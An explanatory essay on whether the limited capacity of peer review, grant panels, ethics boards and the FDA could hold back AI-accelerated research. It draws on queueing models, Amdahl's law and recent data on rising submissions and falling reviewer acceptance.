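# Peer review, funding and regulatory approval capacity as limits on AI-accelerated research

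## What do journals, funders, ethics boards and regulators decide?

People outside a research team judge its work mainly through peer review, funding decisions and regulatory approval. In peer review, other experts in the field assess a paper or proposal. Journals use these reviews to choose what to publish, and funding agencies use them to choose what to fund. An ethics board must also approve research on people before it starts, and a regulator must approve a new drug before a company may sell it. AI is making papers, proposals and drug candidates easier to produce, but these institutions still have to judge many of them with a limited number of experts.

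If AI produced ten times as many sound papers, proposals and drug candidates as researchers do today, the approval needed before anyone could use them would depend on the type of work. A theorem usually needs none, because a mathematician who has followed the proof can build on it immediately. By law, a drug needs approval from both an ethics board and a regulator. Running an experiment doesn't require a grant agency's permission, but most academic scientists need someone to fund it.

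A single medical idea can require nearly all of these decisions. For example, a US university group working with an AI system might find a compound that may slow kidney scarring.

### The grant

The group needs money for laboratory and animal work, so it applies to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. According to NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process*, federal law requires peer review of such applications, which NIH carries out in two rounds. First, a panel of scientists judges the proposal's scientific and technical merit. The proposal then goes to the advisory council of the institute that would fund it. The council, made up of scientists and some members of the public, considers whether the project fits the institute's mission.

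At the NIH, councils recommend which applications to fund and the institute's director makes the final choice, according to the NIH Center for Scientific Review (2022), the office that organises the scientific panels. At NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, an application cannot receive funding without council approval, but staff may still give an approved application less than the amount requested, or nothing.

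People disagree about how much the scientists' scores should count. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a post on a biomedical researcher's blog, describes NIH proposals to hide scores and percentile rankings so that programme staff weigh the science more broadly. An order giving political appointees power over grants would move the decision further from the panels. *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge of NIH* (Mogensen) reports scientists' warnings that the order would upend American research.

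The panel members are mostly university scientists who review on top of their own research for a token payment, and taxpayers pay for the NIH's staff. A rejected group loses only this funding, and can revise and reapply or try a charity or a company. By DrugMonkey's account, the share of applications that get funded fell from about 20% in recent years to about 13% in fiscal 2025. The main cause was a change in budgeting that committed several years of a grant's money at once, which left many proposals with excellent scores unfunded. More reviewers would not have changed that. If the number of sound proposals grew tenfold on the same budget, most of the additional ones would be turned down.

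### Permission to test the drug in people

If the group gets funding and the animal results are promising, it still needs clearance from two separate bodies before it can give the compound to a patient.

In the United States, an ethics board is called an institutional review board, or IRB. The federal rules for drug trials, set out in *Institutional Review Boards* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, require at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are not, and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board checks that a trial keeps risks to patients as low as sound design allows, and that those risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained. It also reviews how the researchers choose their subjects and obtain their consent. Its role does not include deciding whether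 the compound being tested is the best use of money. Under the rules, it also leaves aside the long-range effects of applying what the trial discovers, such as effects on public policy.

The hospital or university usually pays for the ethics board, though some companies pay a commercial one. A refusal stops the trial at that institution. Hospital officials cannot overturn it, though they can block a trial that the board has approved. Running the trial anyway would gain the group little, since the regulator may disregard data from a trial that no board approved. The board must review an approved trial at least once a year and can suspend it.

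The other body is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The trial's sponsor, the company or group responsible for it, files an investigational new drug application (IND). Under the eCFR, the application takes effect thirty days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". Grounds for a hold on a first trial include an unreasonable and significant risk to the subjects, unqualified investigators, or too little information to assess the risk. The FDA can also hold a later, larger trial if its design clearly cannot meet its objectives. No subject may receive the drug while a proposed trial is on hold.

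The sponsor pays no fee for this application, but preparing it costs money, and a hold can require more work from the group. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which drug companies work with research institutions and the agency reads parts of an application as they become ready, hoping to find problems before the thirty days begin. The wording is stricter for devices. CustomsMobile's *FDA and IRB approval*, a copy of the regulation, bars a sponsor from starting any part of an investigation until both the board and the FDA have approved it.

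### Permission to sell it

By the time the trials end, a company has probably taken over from the university. The company then files a marketing application, which asks for permission to sell the drug. Under the federal statute *New drugs* in the U.S. Code, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The company must submit full reports of its studies of safety and effectiveness, the drug's exact composition, a description of how it makes the drug, and the proposed label.

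The FDA reviews the company's own evidence to decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended patients, according to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. It does not repeat the trials. A risk that would rule out a treatment for mild headaches may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal disease with no other therapy. Because every drug has side effects, the FDA notes, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks.

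Several specialists share the review of a drug application. FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* lists a medical officer for the clinical studies, a toxicology specialist for the animal studies and a statistician who checks the trial against its analysis plan and runs further analyses. Others study how the body absorbs and clears the drug. Chemists and microbiologists examine the manufacturing, and a project manager tries to keep the review on schedule.

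The companies pay for much of this through user fees. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the fee for an application with clinical data as $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027. If the FDA is not satisfied, it sends a "complete response letter", and the drug stays off the market. The company can answer the objections and resubmit, normally without paying the application fee again.

### Publication

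The group will also want to publish, perhaps several times along the way. A journal editor sends the manuscript to a few experts, who assess whether the methods are sound, whether the results support the claims and whether any of the work is new. The journal seldom pays these reviewers. If it rejects the paper, the group can submit it to another journal or post it as a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review.

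When deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA reads the full study reports, which contain far more than a published article. Its decision does not depend on journals, and it can approve a drug whose main trial no journal has published.

### Permission, money and certification

Ethics approval, the IND and marketing approval are legal permissions. Better evidence may win them, but neither money nor the good opinion of colleagues can replace them. Funders decide whether to provide money, so an applicant with another source can ignore a refusal. Journal review certifies that somebody competent has looked at the work, but readers are free to disregard it. Hiring committees and grant panels often take it into account, so a rejection may feel as serious to a scientist as a legal ban, although it does not prevent a compound from moving forward.

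The legal permissions also have limited scope. The University of Nevada, Reno's *53. DHHS Regulations*, for example, applies the federal ethics criteria to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and lets the university's board adapt them for other studies that carry minimal risk. Our kidney trial clearly falls under the federal rules, but a privately funded survey about sleep might not.

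These approvals also differ in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond, which matters a good deal if the number of applications jumps. With an IND, the sponsor may begin after thirty days if the FDA hasn't responded and the ethics board has agreed. A shortage of reviewers is not among the FDA's grounds for a hold. Ethics board approval and marketing approval, however, must be given explicitly. Under the U.S. Code, the government must act on a marketing application within 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, but the company still cannot sell the product if that deadline passes without a decision. An overload would therefore first lead to less thorough review at the IND stage and to delays at the marketing stage.

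### Slow is not the same as full

A driving-test centre with four examiners, each able to give seven tests a day, has a *capacity* of 28 tests a day, the most it can sustain with its present staff and rules. If only 15 people book each day, its *throughput*, the number of decisions it makes in a given period, is 15 a day. Its *delay*, the time from booking to result, may be six weeks even though the test lasts forty minutes. If all 28 places fill every day, the centre has become a *bottleneck*, the stage whose capacity or delay limits the whole process. The town would then gain no extra drivers even if driving schools taught twice as fast.

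Delay and capacity can vary independently. If the centre held tests on only one day each quarter, with a hundred examiners, learners would wait for weeks, yet the centre would test 700 of them in a day. A lone examiner with an empty diary can give one person a result within the hour, but couldn't do that for thirty people who rang on the same morning.

NIH panels review grant applications in rounds, so an application waits for months whether the round is light or heavy. A panel can take in more applications by discussing a smaller share of them. Triage is a quick first sorting that decides which proposals get a full discussion, and DrugMonkey reports that the triage line stood at 33% over three recent rounds. For certain studies with minimal risk, an ethics board's chair or one experienced member can approve the research without a meeting. This can be very quick, but a few dozen extra protocols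 could fill that person's month.

The FDA says it aims to complete a standard review of a marketing application in ten months and a priority review in six. These targets cover only how long a review takes, so they do not show whether the agency could handle twice as many applications in the same time.

### Why capacity is hard to add

Most journals cannot easily hire more reviewers when submissions rise, because they do not pay reviewers. Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, interviewed 14 people who help run leading conferences on AI and on human–computer interaction, where peer review works much as it does at journals. All of them said the system was already under strain before generative AI arrived. One put the load at 8 to 15 reviews per committee member for a single conference. Another said that experienced reviewers had become hard to find, and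 that early-career students were filling the gap with weaker reviews. These interviews cover two fast-growing fields and cannot be generalised to medicine, but the mechanism they describe, more papers for the same small pool of volunteers, does not depend on the field.

Journals have faced a shortage of reviewing capacity before. Chakravorti and colleagues recount that early editors judged submissions more or less alone, then turned to outside experts as science grew and split into specialities. This expanded capacity, but it relied on the experts' spare time, which is now in short supply.

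Regulators pay their reviewers, but they need reviewers with specific expertise. A second toxicologist can't help a team that is waiting for a statistician, and both jobs require years of training and practice. Ethics review capacity looks easier to expand. Five suitable people can form a board, and hospitals in the same trial may rely on a single board's review instead of each repeating it.

Congress has renewed the drug user-fee law six times since 1992, always for five years, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) from BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* explains that the FDA sets each year's rates based on its resources and the number of applications it expects from past trends, and gives base revenue for fiscal 2027 as about $1.5 billion before adjustments. Under the formula in the Federal Register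 notice for fiscal 2026, only 20% of fee revenue comes from applications, and the rest comes from annual charges on products already approved.

A fifth of that base is about $303 million, or roughly 66 full application fees. The actual number of applications is higher, since drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt and some applications pay half, but the formula is clearly designed for dozens of full fees a year, not many hundreds. A sudden rise in applications would bring in some extra money at once, but most of the fee income would not change until the new drugs were on the market, and a forecast based on past trends would miss the start of the surge. The current law expires on September 30, 2027. If Congress keeps to its usual cycle, the next law will run until September 2032.

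## When does a review stage set the pace of research?

A review stage can slow research through its delay or through its limited capacity, and the two follow different arithmetic.

### If discovery took no time

Suppose a project spends a share p of its total time on discovery, and AI makes that part s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

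times faster. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967 about computers that speed up only part of their work.

A four-year project with two years of discovery and two years of review and approval has a p of one half. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the project takes 2.2 years and runs about 1.8 times as fast. If discovery becomes instant, the two years of review remain and the project runs twice as fast, which is the most that speeding up discovery can achieve. Cutting the review to one year would then double the speed again.

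Whether a review stage sets the pace depends heavily on p, the share of total time that discovery takes. If discovery takes 99% of the time, making it a hundred times faster speeds up the whole process about fifty times. If it takes 10%, making it ten thousand times faster speeds up the whole process by only 11%. People who disagree about whether review will hold back AI-accelerated research are often assuming different values of p without stating them. For a drug, the time outside discovery includes years of trials as well as the regulator's own review, so a single figure for "approval" would be misleading.

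Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a similar approach for whole fields of research. In his model, AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law is the extreme case, in which a faster laboratory cannot make up for a slow review. This may overstate the bottleneck in some cases, since better discovery might produce manuscripts that need one round of revision instead of three.

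The law also assumes a fixed amount of work. If AI lets a laboratory run ten projects at once and reviewers can handle all ten, each project may still spend two years in review, but the laboratory produces ten results instead of one.

### When the queue fills

In the simplest model of a queue, a single reviewer handles one paper at a time. The average time from a paper's arrival to its decision is

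1 / (capacity − arrivals).

The table shows the results for a reviewer who can handle 100 papers a month, counting a month as 30 days.

| Papers arriving each month | Average time to a decision | Average number of papers waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |

Going from 80 to 95 papers, a rise of less than a fifth, quadruples the delay. The reviewer could still get through every paper in an average month, but papers come in bunches, and a reviewer with little spare time takes a long time to clear each bunch. An institution can therefore seem to have enough capacity for years and then slow down sharply after a modest rise in submissions.

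Once arrivals reach 100 a month, the average never settles and the backlog grows without end. The further arrivals exceed 100, the faster it grows. With 110 arrivals a month, the backlog reaches about 120 papers after a year, and a new paper waits a little over five weeks. With 200 arrivals a month, the backlog reaches 1,200 papers in the same time, and a new paper waits a year.

The formula assumes that papers arrive at random around a steady average and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that every author waits as long as necessary, and that the reviewer never rushes or turns a paper away. A real journal has many reviewers working at once, each of whom may take weeks. Its decisions are therefore slow even when no paper is waiting for a reviewer, and the queue adds little delay until the journal is very close to its review capacity.

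The assumption that everyone waits is the least realistic. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) models an author who compares the likely gain from trying a journal with the gain from going straight to the next journal down in rank. A long wait makes the first option less attractive, so fewer authors submit as the queue lengthens.

Editors can also change how much reviewing each paper gets. Fourie measures a journal's capacity in completed reviewers' reports, because many submissions never reach a reviewer. A journal that receives 1,000 papers a year, sends half of them out for review and gets two reports on each needs 1,000 reports. If submissions double and the supply of reports stays the same, the editors can send out a quarter of the papers and reject the rest themselves (desk rejection), or keep sending out half and settle for one report each. In both cases the journal decides on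 twice as many papers with no growth in its queue, but each paper gets half as much expert attention on average, so the overload doesn't show up as a longer delay.

Desk rejection reduces the load on one journal more than on the system as a whole, since many rejected papers go to another journal and use up an editor's time there. Some institutions therefore limit submissions. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the preprint server arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, and that several journals have also set quotas. *California Management Review* added a submission fee in September because its existing caps had not been enough.

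Forecasts that peer review will collapse often depend on assuming that journals will not adapt. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulation of AI's effects on academic publishing, produced large backlogs and extreme rates of desk rejection. The paper attributes much of this to its assumption that journals would accept no more papers than they do now.

### Four conditions

A rise in submissions makes review a limit on progress only if researchers cannot skip the review, review capacity does not grow with demand, reviewers cannot pick out the important submissions first, and later work has to wait for the decision.

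A slow last stage is weak evidence that an institution is causing the delay, because physical testing can also take time. A programmer who writes a faster sorting routine can put it online without review, and others can try it within the hour, while a company needs approval before it can sell a new drug. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that AI can run through almost every stage of software development on a computer, including the testing, while drugs and chips need physical tests. A chip designer needs no equivalent of drug approval, but somebody still has to make the chip and see whether it works.

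Whether reviewing capacity grows with demand depends partly on who writes the extra papers. A conference that attracts twice as many scientists can recruit twice as many reviewers, but it gains no reviewers if the same scientists each use AI to write twice as many papers. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) estimate in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that reviewing a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes six hours of expert time, or two hours for each of three reviews. They propose a system that takes about 3.4 hours per paper and requires every submission to name one of its authors to do a share of the reviewing. The supply of reviewing would then rise automatically with the number of papers, but so would each person's workload. A team that submitted twenty papers would have to do 68 hours of reviewing.

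AI reviewers would avoid that problem, because a conference can buy more computing time far more easily than it can find more experts. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. The trial showed that AI reviewing could handle that volume. It did not test whether the conference could manage with fewer human reviewers, because each paper also received at least two human reviews in the same phase.

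Even a backlog that grows without end can be fairly harmless if reviewers can pick out the important work. The reviewer in the earlier example can handle 100 papers a month and now receives 110. Suppose ten of those papers matter a great deal, and the reviewer recognises them on sight and drops everything else when one arrives. The queue formula then applies to those ten alone, and they wait about eight hours on average. The backlog still grows by ten papers a month, but only with papers that matter less.

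NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two separate committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Arbuzov and colleagues built a simulation to match those results. In it, the conference accepts 98% of papers in the top 0.5% but only about half of those ranked between the top 10% and the top 25%. If that is right, reviewers recognise outstanding papers much more reliably than they separate good ones from fairly good ones, which is encouraging for progress. However, the simulation defines quality as whatever readers' judgements have in common, so a correct idea that most experts dislike would count as a poor paper.

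The cheaper system that Arbuzov and colleagues propose is meant to improve this sorting. An AI check screens out 200 of every 1,000 submissions. Researchers who submitted other papers then rank the remaining 800 from short summaries, and only the best 300 get full reviews. In the simulation, a paper in the top 10% but not the top 3% is accepted 95.5% of the time, compared with 74% under the present system. But nobody has measured how accurately scientists can rank papers from such summaries. The main simulation assumes that one reader's ranking from a summary is as accurate as one full review, which seems generous.

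AI may also make a quick read a less reliable guide to quality. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) warns that AI-assisted grant proposals are converging on the vocabulary, structure and citations that panels reward, whether or not the ideas have any depth. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 18,787 submissions, that the link between acceptance and later citations has weakened. Panels that once sorted proposals quickly by how well they were written may have to study many more of them closely.

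Finally, a review stage sets the pace only if later work has to wait for its decision. At some leading economics journals, the average time from submission to acceptance exceeds two years, according to research that Lawford cites. But economists read and build on each other's working papers, so a two-year delay at the journal need not put the field two years behind, though it may well hold up the author's promotion. In contrast, researchers cannot enrol any patients until an ethics board agrees.

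A review that researchers cannot skip, and that their next step depends on, slows their project even when there is no queue. In Amdahl's formula, its normal duration is part of the work that AI discovery does not speed up. Without a queue, hiring more staff would help only if it shortened each review.

### Does checking become the scarce input?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones make a general version of the bottleneck argument. They suggest that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and they apply this to producing ideas as well as goods. If machines take over some research tasks but people must still do others, and more machine work cannot replace the human work, output eventually depends on the supply of people. Review could plausibly be one of the tasks left to people.

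Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will be the scarce input across the economy. In their model, every task has two costs. The cost of having AI do the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having an expert check the result is the expert's wage multiplied by the time errors take to appear, divided by the expert's experience. More computing power does not directly change the cost of checking.

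Suppose a study costs $10,000 to produce and $1,000 to check, so checking is about 9% of the total. If AI cuts the production cost to $100 and checking still costs $1,000, checking becomes about 91% of the total. A university with $110,000 could then produce and check 100 studies instead of ten.

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of good checkers to shrink as well, because experts learn by doing routine work early in their careers and AI is taking over that work. As a sign of this, they cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. That figure comes from the wider labour market and does not measure the training of scientists, but a researcher who has never analysed a messy data set is likely to be a poorer judge of somebody else's analysis.

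They also doubt that AI can fill the gap by checking its own output. If the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it share blind spots, errors will get past both, and the institution will overestimate how much it has verified. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) develops the broader argument into a formal model of peer review.

Under the model, people will often use unchecked results where nothing prevents them, so not all the extra work will sit in a queue, and the errors will surface later. The effect of a review shortage on research would therefore depend on whether unreviewed work can be used. Unreviewed papers would circulate and some would mislead their readers, while the law would keep unreviewed drugs off the market.

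Catalini and colleagues make an exception for work that is much easier to check than to produce. Their examples include mathematical proofs and predictions of how proteins fold, where a person can confirm an answer without knowing how the AI reached it. Thalidomide is their example of the opposite extreme, since chemists could make it before biologists could establish its long-term effects.

The argument also depends partly on how the model defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable, such as whether a program passes a test, the model treats it as ordinary work that a machine can do, and only the remaining checks count as verification. Each kind of checking that AI learns to do reliably therefore stops counting as verification, so what is left will always look hard to automate. This does not make the argument wrong, but the important question is how much checking remains, and the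 model does not measure that for science.

### The reward for removing a bottleneck

The natural reply is that a shortage makes verification more valuable, so people will work harder to expand or automate it. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes this kind of response in its model of economic growth. In the model, firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people, so higher wages for the remaining human tasks lead firms to automate them sooner.

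Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support the reply. They calculate that if no further tasks had been automated in US private business after 1950, 87% of its productivity growth between then and 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have produced little of the growth. The estimate is rough because it relies on a step they call "heroic", which was to ask ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when.

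The same work gives reason to expect the process to take decades. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth in the simulation reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, after the last of the hard tasks has been automated. These simulations cover the entire economy, and review could move faster or slower.

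Catalini and colleagues accept much of this reply. They recommend making companies liable for the harm their AI causes, which would make them willing to spend more on checking. They also favour simulated practice to train experts faster, and tools that condense what an AI did into something a person can assess. Authors could also make their work easier to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) notes that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct it. Spending five extra hours laying out the evidence would be worthwhile if it saved twenty readers half an hour each.

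But the reward often goes to someone other than the person who could do the work. In that example, the author spends five hours and the readers benefit. Journal reviewers are mostly volunteers, so a shortage of them does not raise their pay. Fourie surveyed 500 economics journals and found that only ten paid reviewers in any form. He cautions that one cannot tell from the fees journals charge whether paying reviewers would produce more reviews.

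Drug companies, which already pay user fees, are better placed to respond. Selling a successful drug a month earlier can be worth a great deal to them, so they would have good reason to support higher fees if a shortage of reviewers were delaying their products. However, the fee law is renewed every five years, which could delay an increase. Money has less effect on rules about who must decide, such as the requirement that a US ethics board have at least five members.

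*AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* predicts that authors will use AI to satisfy automated screening, which will make the screening decisions less informative. This seems most likely where screening is based on the writing. Polished prose helps an author much less when the reviewer runs the code or checks a proof line by line.

How much automation could raise review capacity depends on how much of the reviewers' work it can take over. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a fixed number of people become more productive as machines take on more tasks, because the people concentrate on the ones that remain. If AI could reliably do half the work of reviewing a paper, the same experts could review twice as many papers. If it could do nine-tenths, they could review ten times as many. Capacity would then rise further only if AI could also do some of the last tenth, however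 well it did the rest.

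## Have submissions outgrown journals, conferences and preprint servers?

Submissions are growing much faster than they did before generative AI, but at the journals with the best long-run data, the number of reviews that experts agree to write has barely risen. Decisions have slowed less than this gap would suggest, probably because editors now reject many more papers without sending them to reviewers.

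### How fast are submissions growing?

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Growth also sped up within those two years. The research institute Data & Society gives a figure of 26,000 for September 2025, so submissions rose by about 26% in the first year and 55% in the second.

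arXiv does not peer review papers, but volunteer moderators check that each one fits its subject category and meets basic scholarly standards before it goes public. Boboris reports that September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for these moderators and arXiv's staff, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

Journals and conferences are growing quickly too. Achim cites company reports for Elsevier and Springer Nature, two of the largest scientific publishers, along with arXiv's annual totals. The figures for the AI conference AAAI come from Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

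| Where | Period | Submissions before | Submissions after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, September only | 2024 to 2026 | 20,569 | 40,363 | 96% in two years |
| arXiv, whole year | 2024 to 2025 | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14% |
| Elsevier | 2024 to 2025 | 3.5 million | more than 4.2 million | about 20% |
| Springer Nature | 2024 to 2025 | under 2.4 million | 3.1 million | more than 30% |
| AAAI conference | 2025 to 2026 | about 14,500 | nearly 29,000 | about 100% |

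Elsevier and Springer Nature together received about 1.4 million more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. For comparison, Achim cites an estimate that the number of published papers grew by 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

More recent figures come from ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to handle submissions. Dahl (2026) reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that journals using ScholarOne received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after 17% growth the year before. Dahl runs ScholarOne for its owner, Silverchair.

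Journal submissions can grow faster than the number of papers, because a manuscript is counted again each time its author tries another journal. If every journal accepts half of what it receives and authors keep submitting until one accepts, each paper needs two submissions on average. If journals start accepting only a third, each paper needs three, and submissions rise by 50% even though the number of papers hasn't changed. Authors generally post a paper on arXiv only once, so the doubling of arXiv submissions is better evidence that people are writing more papers, although some of the increase may come from authors who did not previously post preprints.

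Submissions have grown faster at small journals than at large ones. On ScholarOne, journals that had received fewer than 15 submissions in the first quarter of 2025 received 81% more a year later, while those with more than 1,500 received 20% more. Dahl points out that low-effort AI papers aimed at journals with weak screening would produce this pattern, but so would legitimate growth in new fields and in countries where research is expanding. Part of the gap may also be a statistical effect, because journals that happened to have a quiet quarter in 2025 were more likely to land in the smallest group, and their submissions would probably have recovered in 2026 anyway. Even if only half of the 81% is real growth, that is a large increase for journals that often rely on part-time editors and volunteers.

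### Are there enough reviewers?

Editors are finding it much harder to recruit reviewers. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary of Silverchair's latest annual report, describes eight years of ScholarOne data. Invitations to review have more than doubled since 2018, while the share accepted fell from 43% that year to 22% in 2024.

Reviewers probably accepted slightly more invitations in 2024 than in 2018, even though their acceptance rate fell from 43% to 22%, because journals sent more than twice as many. At those rates, reviewers would accept 43 of 100 invitations in 2018 and 44 of 200 in 2024.

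Sending more invitations can also lower the acceptance share even if researchers do as much reviewing as before. A researcher willing to write four reviews a year accepts half of eight invitations but only a quarter of sixteen. Achim makes the related point that total reviewing capacity also depends on the size of the reviewer pool.

That pool grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, according to Silverchair. The number of accepted invitations stayed roughly flat, so each person in the pool now agrees to about a third fewer reviews on average. Some reviewers may have cut back, or editors may have added many people who rarely accept. In either case, a supply of reviews that barely grew over six years will struggle to keep up with submissions rising by 17% and then 33% a year.

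Reviewers began turning down more invitations well before generative AI. Fox and colleagues (2017), whom Achim cites, studied six journals in ecology and evolution and counted completed reviews, a stricter measure than accepted invitations. About 56% of invitations led to a review in 2003, compared with 37% in 2015.

Silverchair argues that editors could get more reviews by choosing better whom to ask. People are most likely to accept when they already have a relationship with the editor, and NISO notes that reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accept more often than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe. Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) lists countries where the number of reviewers more than doubled in seven years, including Indonesia, Vietnam and Bangladesh. Editors who keep inviting the same overburdened specialists in the United States and Britain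 may therefore be overlooking available reviewers. But the Asian reviewers may be willing partly because they get fewer invitations, in which case their acceptance rates would fall if editors asked them more often.

A conference can find far more reviewers in a single year, as AAAI did. By Verma's figures, its programme committee, which oversees and carries out peer review, tripled to 28,000 members while submissions doubled, so the number of papers per member fell from about one and a half to about one. The papers had 75,000 different authors, so the organisers had many people they could ask to review.

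Most members of a committee that triples in a year did not serve the year before, and Verma does not report how experienced the new members were. AAAI could clearly obtain more reviews, but their average quality may have fallen.

### Have decisions become slower?

Saver's *Future of peer review* reports that the median time from submission to acceptance in Silverchair's data rose by 23 days between 2018 and 2025. Silverchair's 2025 report puts the usual turnaround at journals around 2020 at 163 to 199 days, so the increase is roughly an eighth.

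The search for reviewers probably accounts for some of those days. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one review, up from 2.3 in 2018. Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, or about four days per invitation. An editor who invites one person at a time would therefore lose about 18 days per review. If the wait per invitation was the same in 2018, the loss then was about nine days, so the longer search would explain about nine of the additional 23 days. The effect is smaller where editors invite several people at once.

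The 23 days apply only to papers that journals eventually accepted. Desk rejection is usually quick, so as it becomes more common, the average wait for a decision across all submissions could fall even while accepted papers take longer.

Dahl reports that desk rejections on ScholarOne rose by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions rose by 43%. For every paper they accepted, editors desk-rejected 1.69 in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17% over the three years.

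The load on reviewers also rose less than submissions did. Dahl doesn't give the share of decisions that were desk rejections in 2022, but if it was 40%, decisions on all other papers rose by about 24%. That is still a substantial increase for volunteers, but much less than 43%.

Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* reports that the journal received 780 submissions that year, 55% more than in 2024, and desk-rejected 87% of them, leaving about 100 for reviewers. If its editors had desk-rejected 80% in 2024, reviewers would have received about 100 papers that year too. Desk rejection would then have kept the entire increase from reaching reviewers, though editors would have had more papers to read.

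Delays can also be reversed. At PLOS ONE, a large journal that reviews papers for soundness rather than importance, the average time from submission to acceptance rose from 181 days at the end of 2021 to 221 days in January 2023. It fell to about 180 days by the end of that year and was still there in the spring of 2025, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reading the Leaves of Publishing Speed* (2025). AI-written papers are very unlikely to have caused the peak, which came about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

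But authors at PLOS ONE still waited longer. Although peer review was no slower than in 2021, production, when the journal prepares an accepted article for release, had become a new source of delay that more reviewers wouldn't have reduced. The time from acceptance to publication exceeded 30 days for most of 2022 and had passed 60 days by early 2025.

In a Silverchair survey about problems with publishing, more authors named having to use multiple logins for submission systems (60%) than the time to an acceptance decision (19%). According to NISO, Silverchair's 2026 report concludes that peer review is under growing strain but still working. *The Future of Peer Review* (2026), from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), calls the system unsustainable and "at a breaking point".

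RoRI based its verdict on a literature review and 39 interviews with funders, publishers, policymakers and others in research. Interviews can show how overworked people feel, but they are a poor way to measure how long decisions take. The data on decision times support Silverchair's milder view up to 2025, but they don't cover 2026, when submissions grew fastest, or measure how carefully anybody read the papers.

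### How much of the growth is due to AI?

AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration in arXiv submissions, though not all of their growth. Between September 2016 and September 2024, submissions grew by about 9.6% a year. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more, nearly two-fifths of the month's total.

Some of the excess may have other causes, such as new interest in AI as a subject. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. A paper about language models counts towards that growth whether or not its authors used one to write it. But ChatGPT had been available for almost two years by September 2024, so the earlier trend probably includes some AI-assisted papers.

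telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, attributes most of arXiv's growth to AI, which lets authors produce boilerplate papers easily. Boboris also describes AI tools as helping to drive it, and says that repositories are receiving more submissions per author each month. This is important evidence, because a growing number of scientists could raise the total without anyone writing faster, but it wouldn't raise the number per author.

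Several other trends were raising output before the current surge. Silverchair's 2025 report shows that output on ScholarOne rose by 39% in medicine and health and by 63% in the social sciences between 2019 and 2024. The average number of authors per journal rose from 304 in 2018 to 401 in 2024. Covid-19 research accounts for part of the medical increase, and the report suggests that output has settled at a permanently higher level.

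Studies of people who start using AI provide more direct evidence. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), whose results Achim cites, estimated that researchers produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts after adopting large language models, depending on the field and the researcher. A scientist who wrote four papers a year would then write about five at the low end and between seven and eight at the high end.

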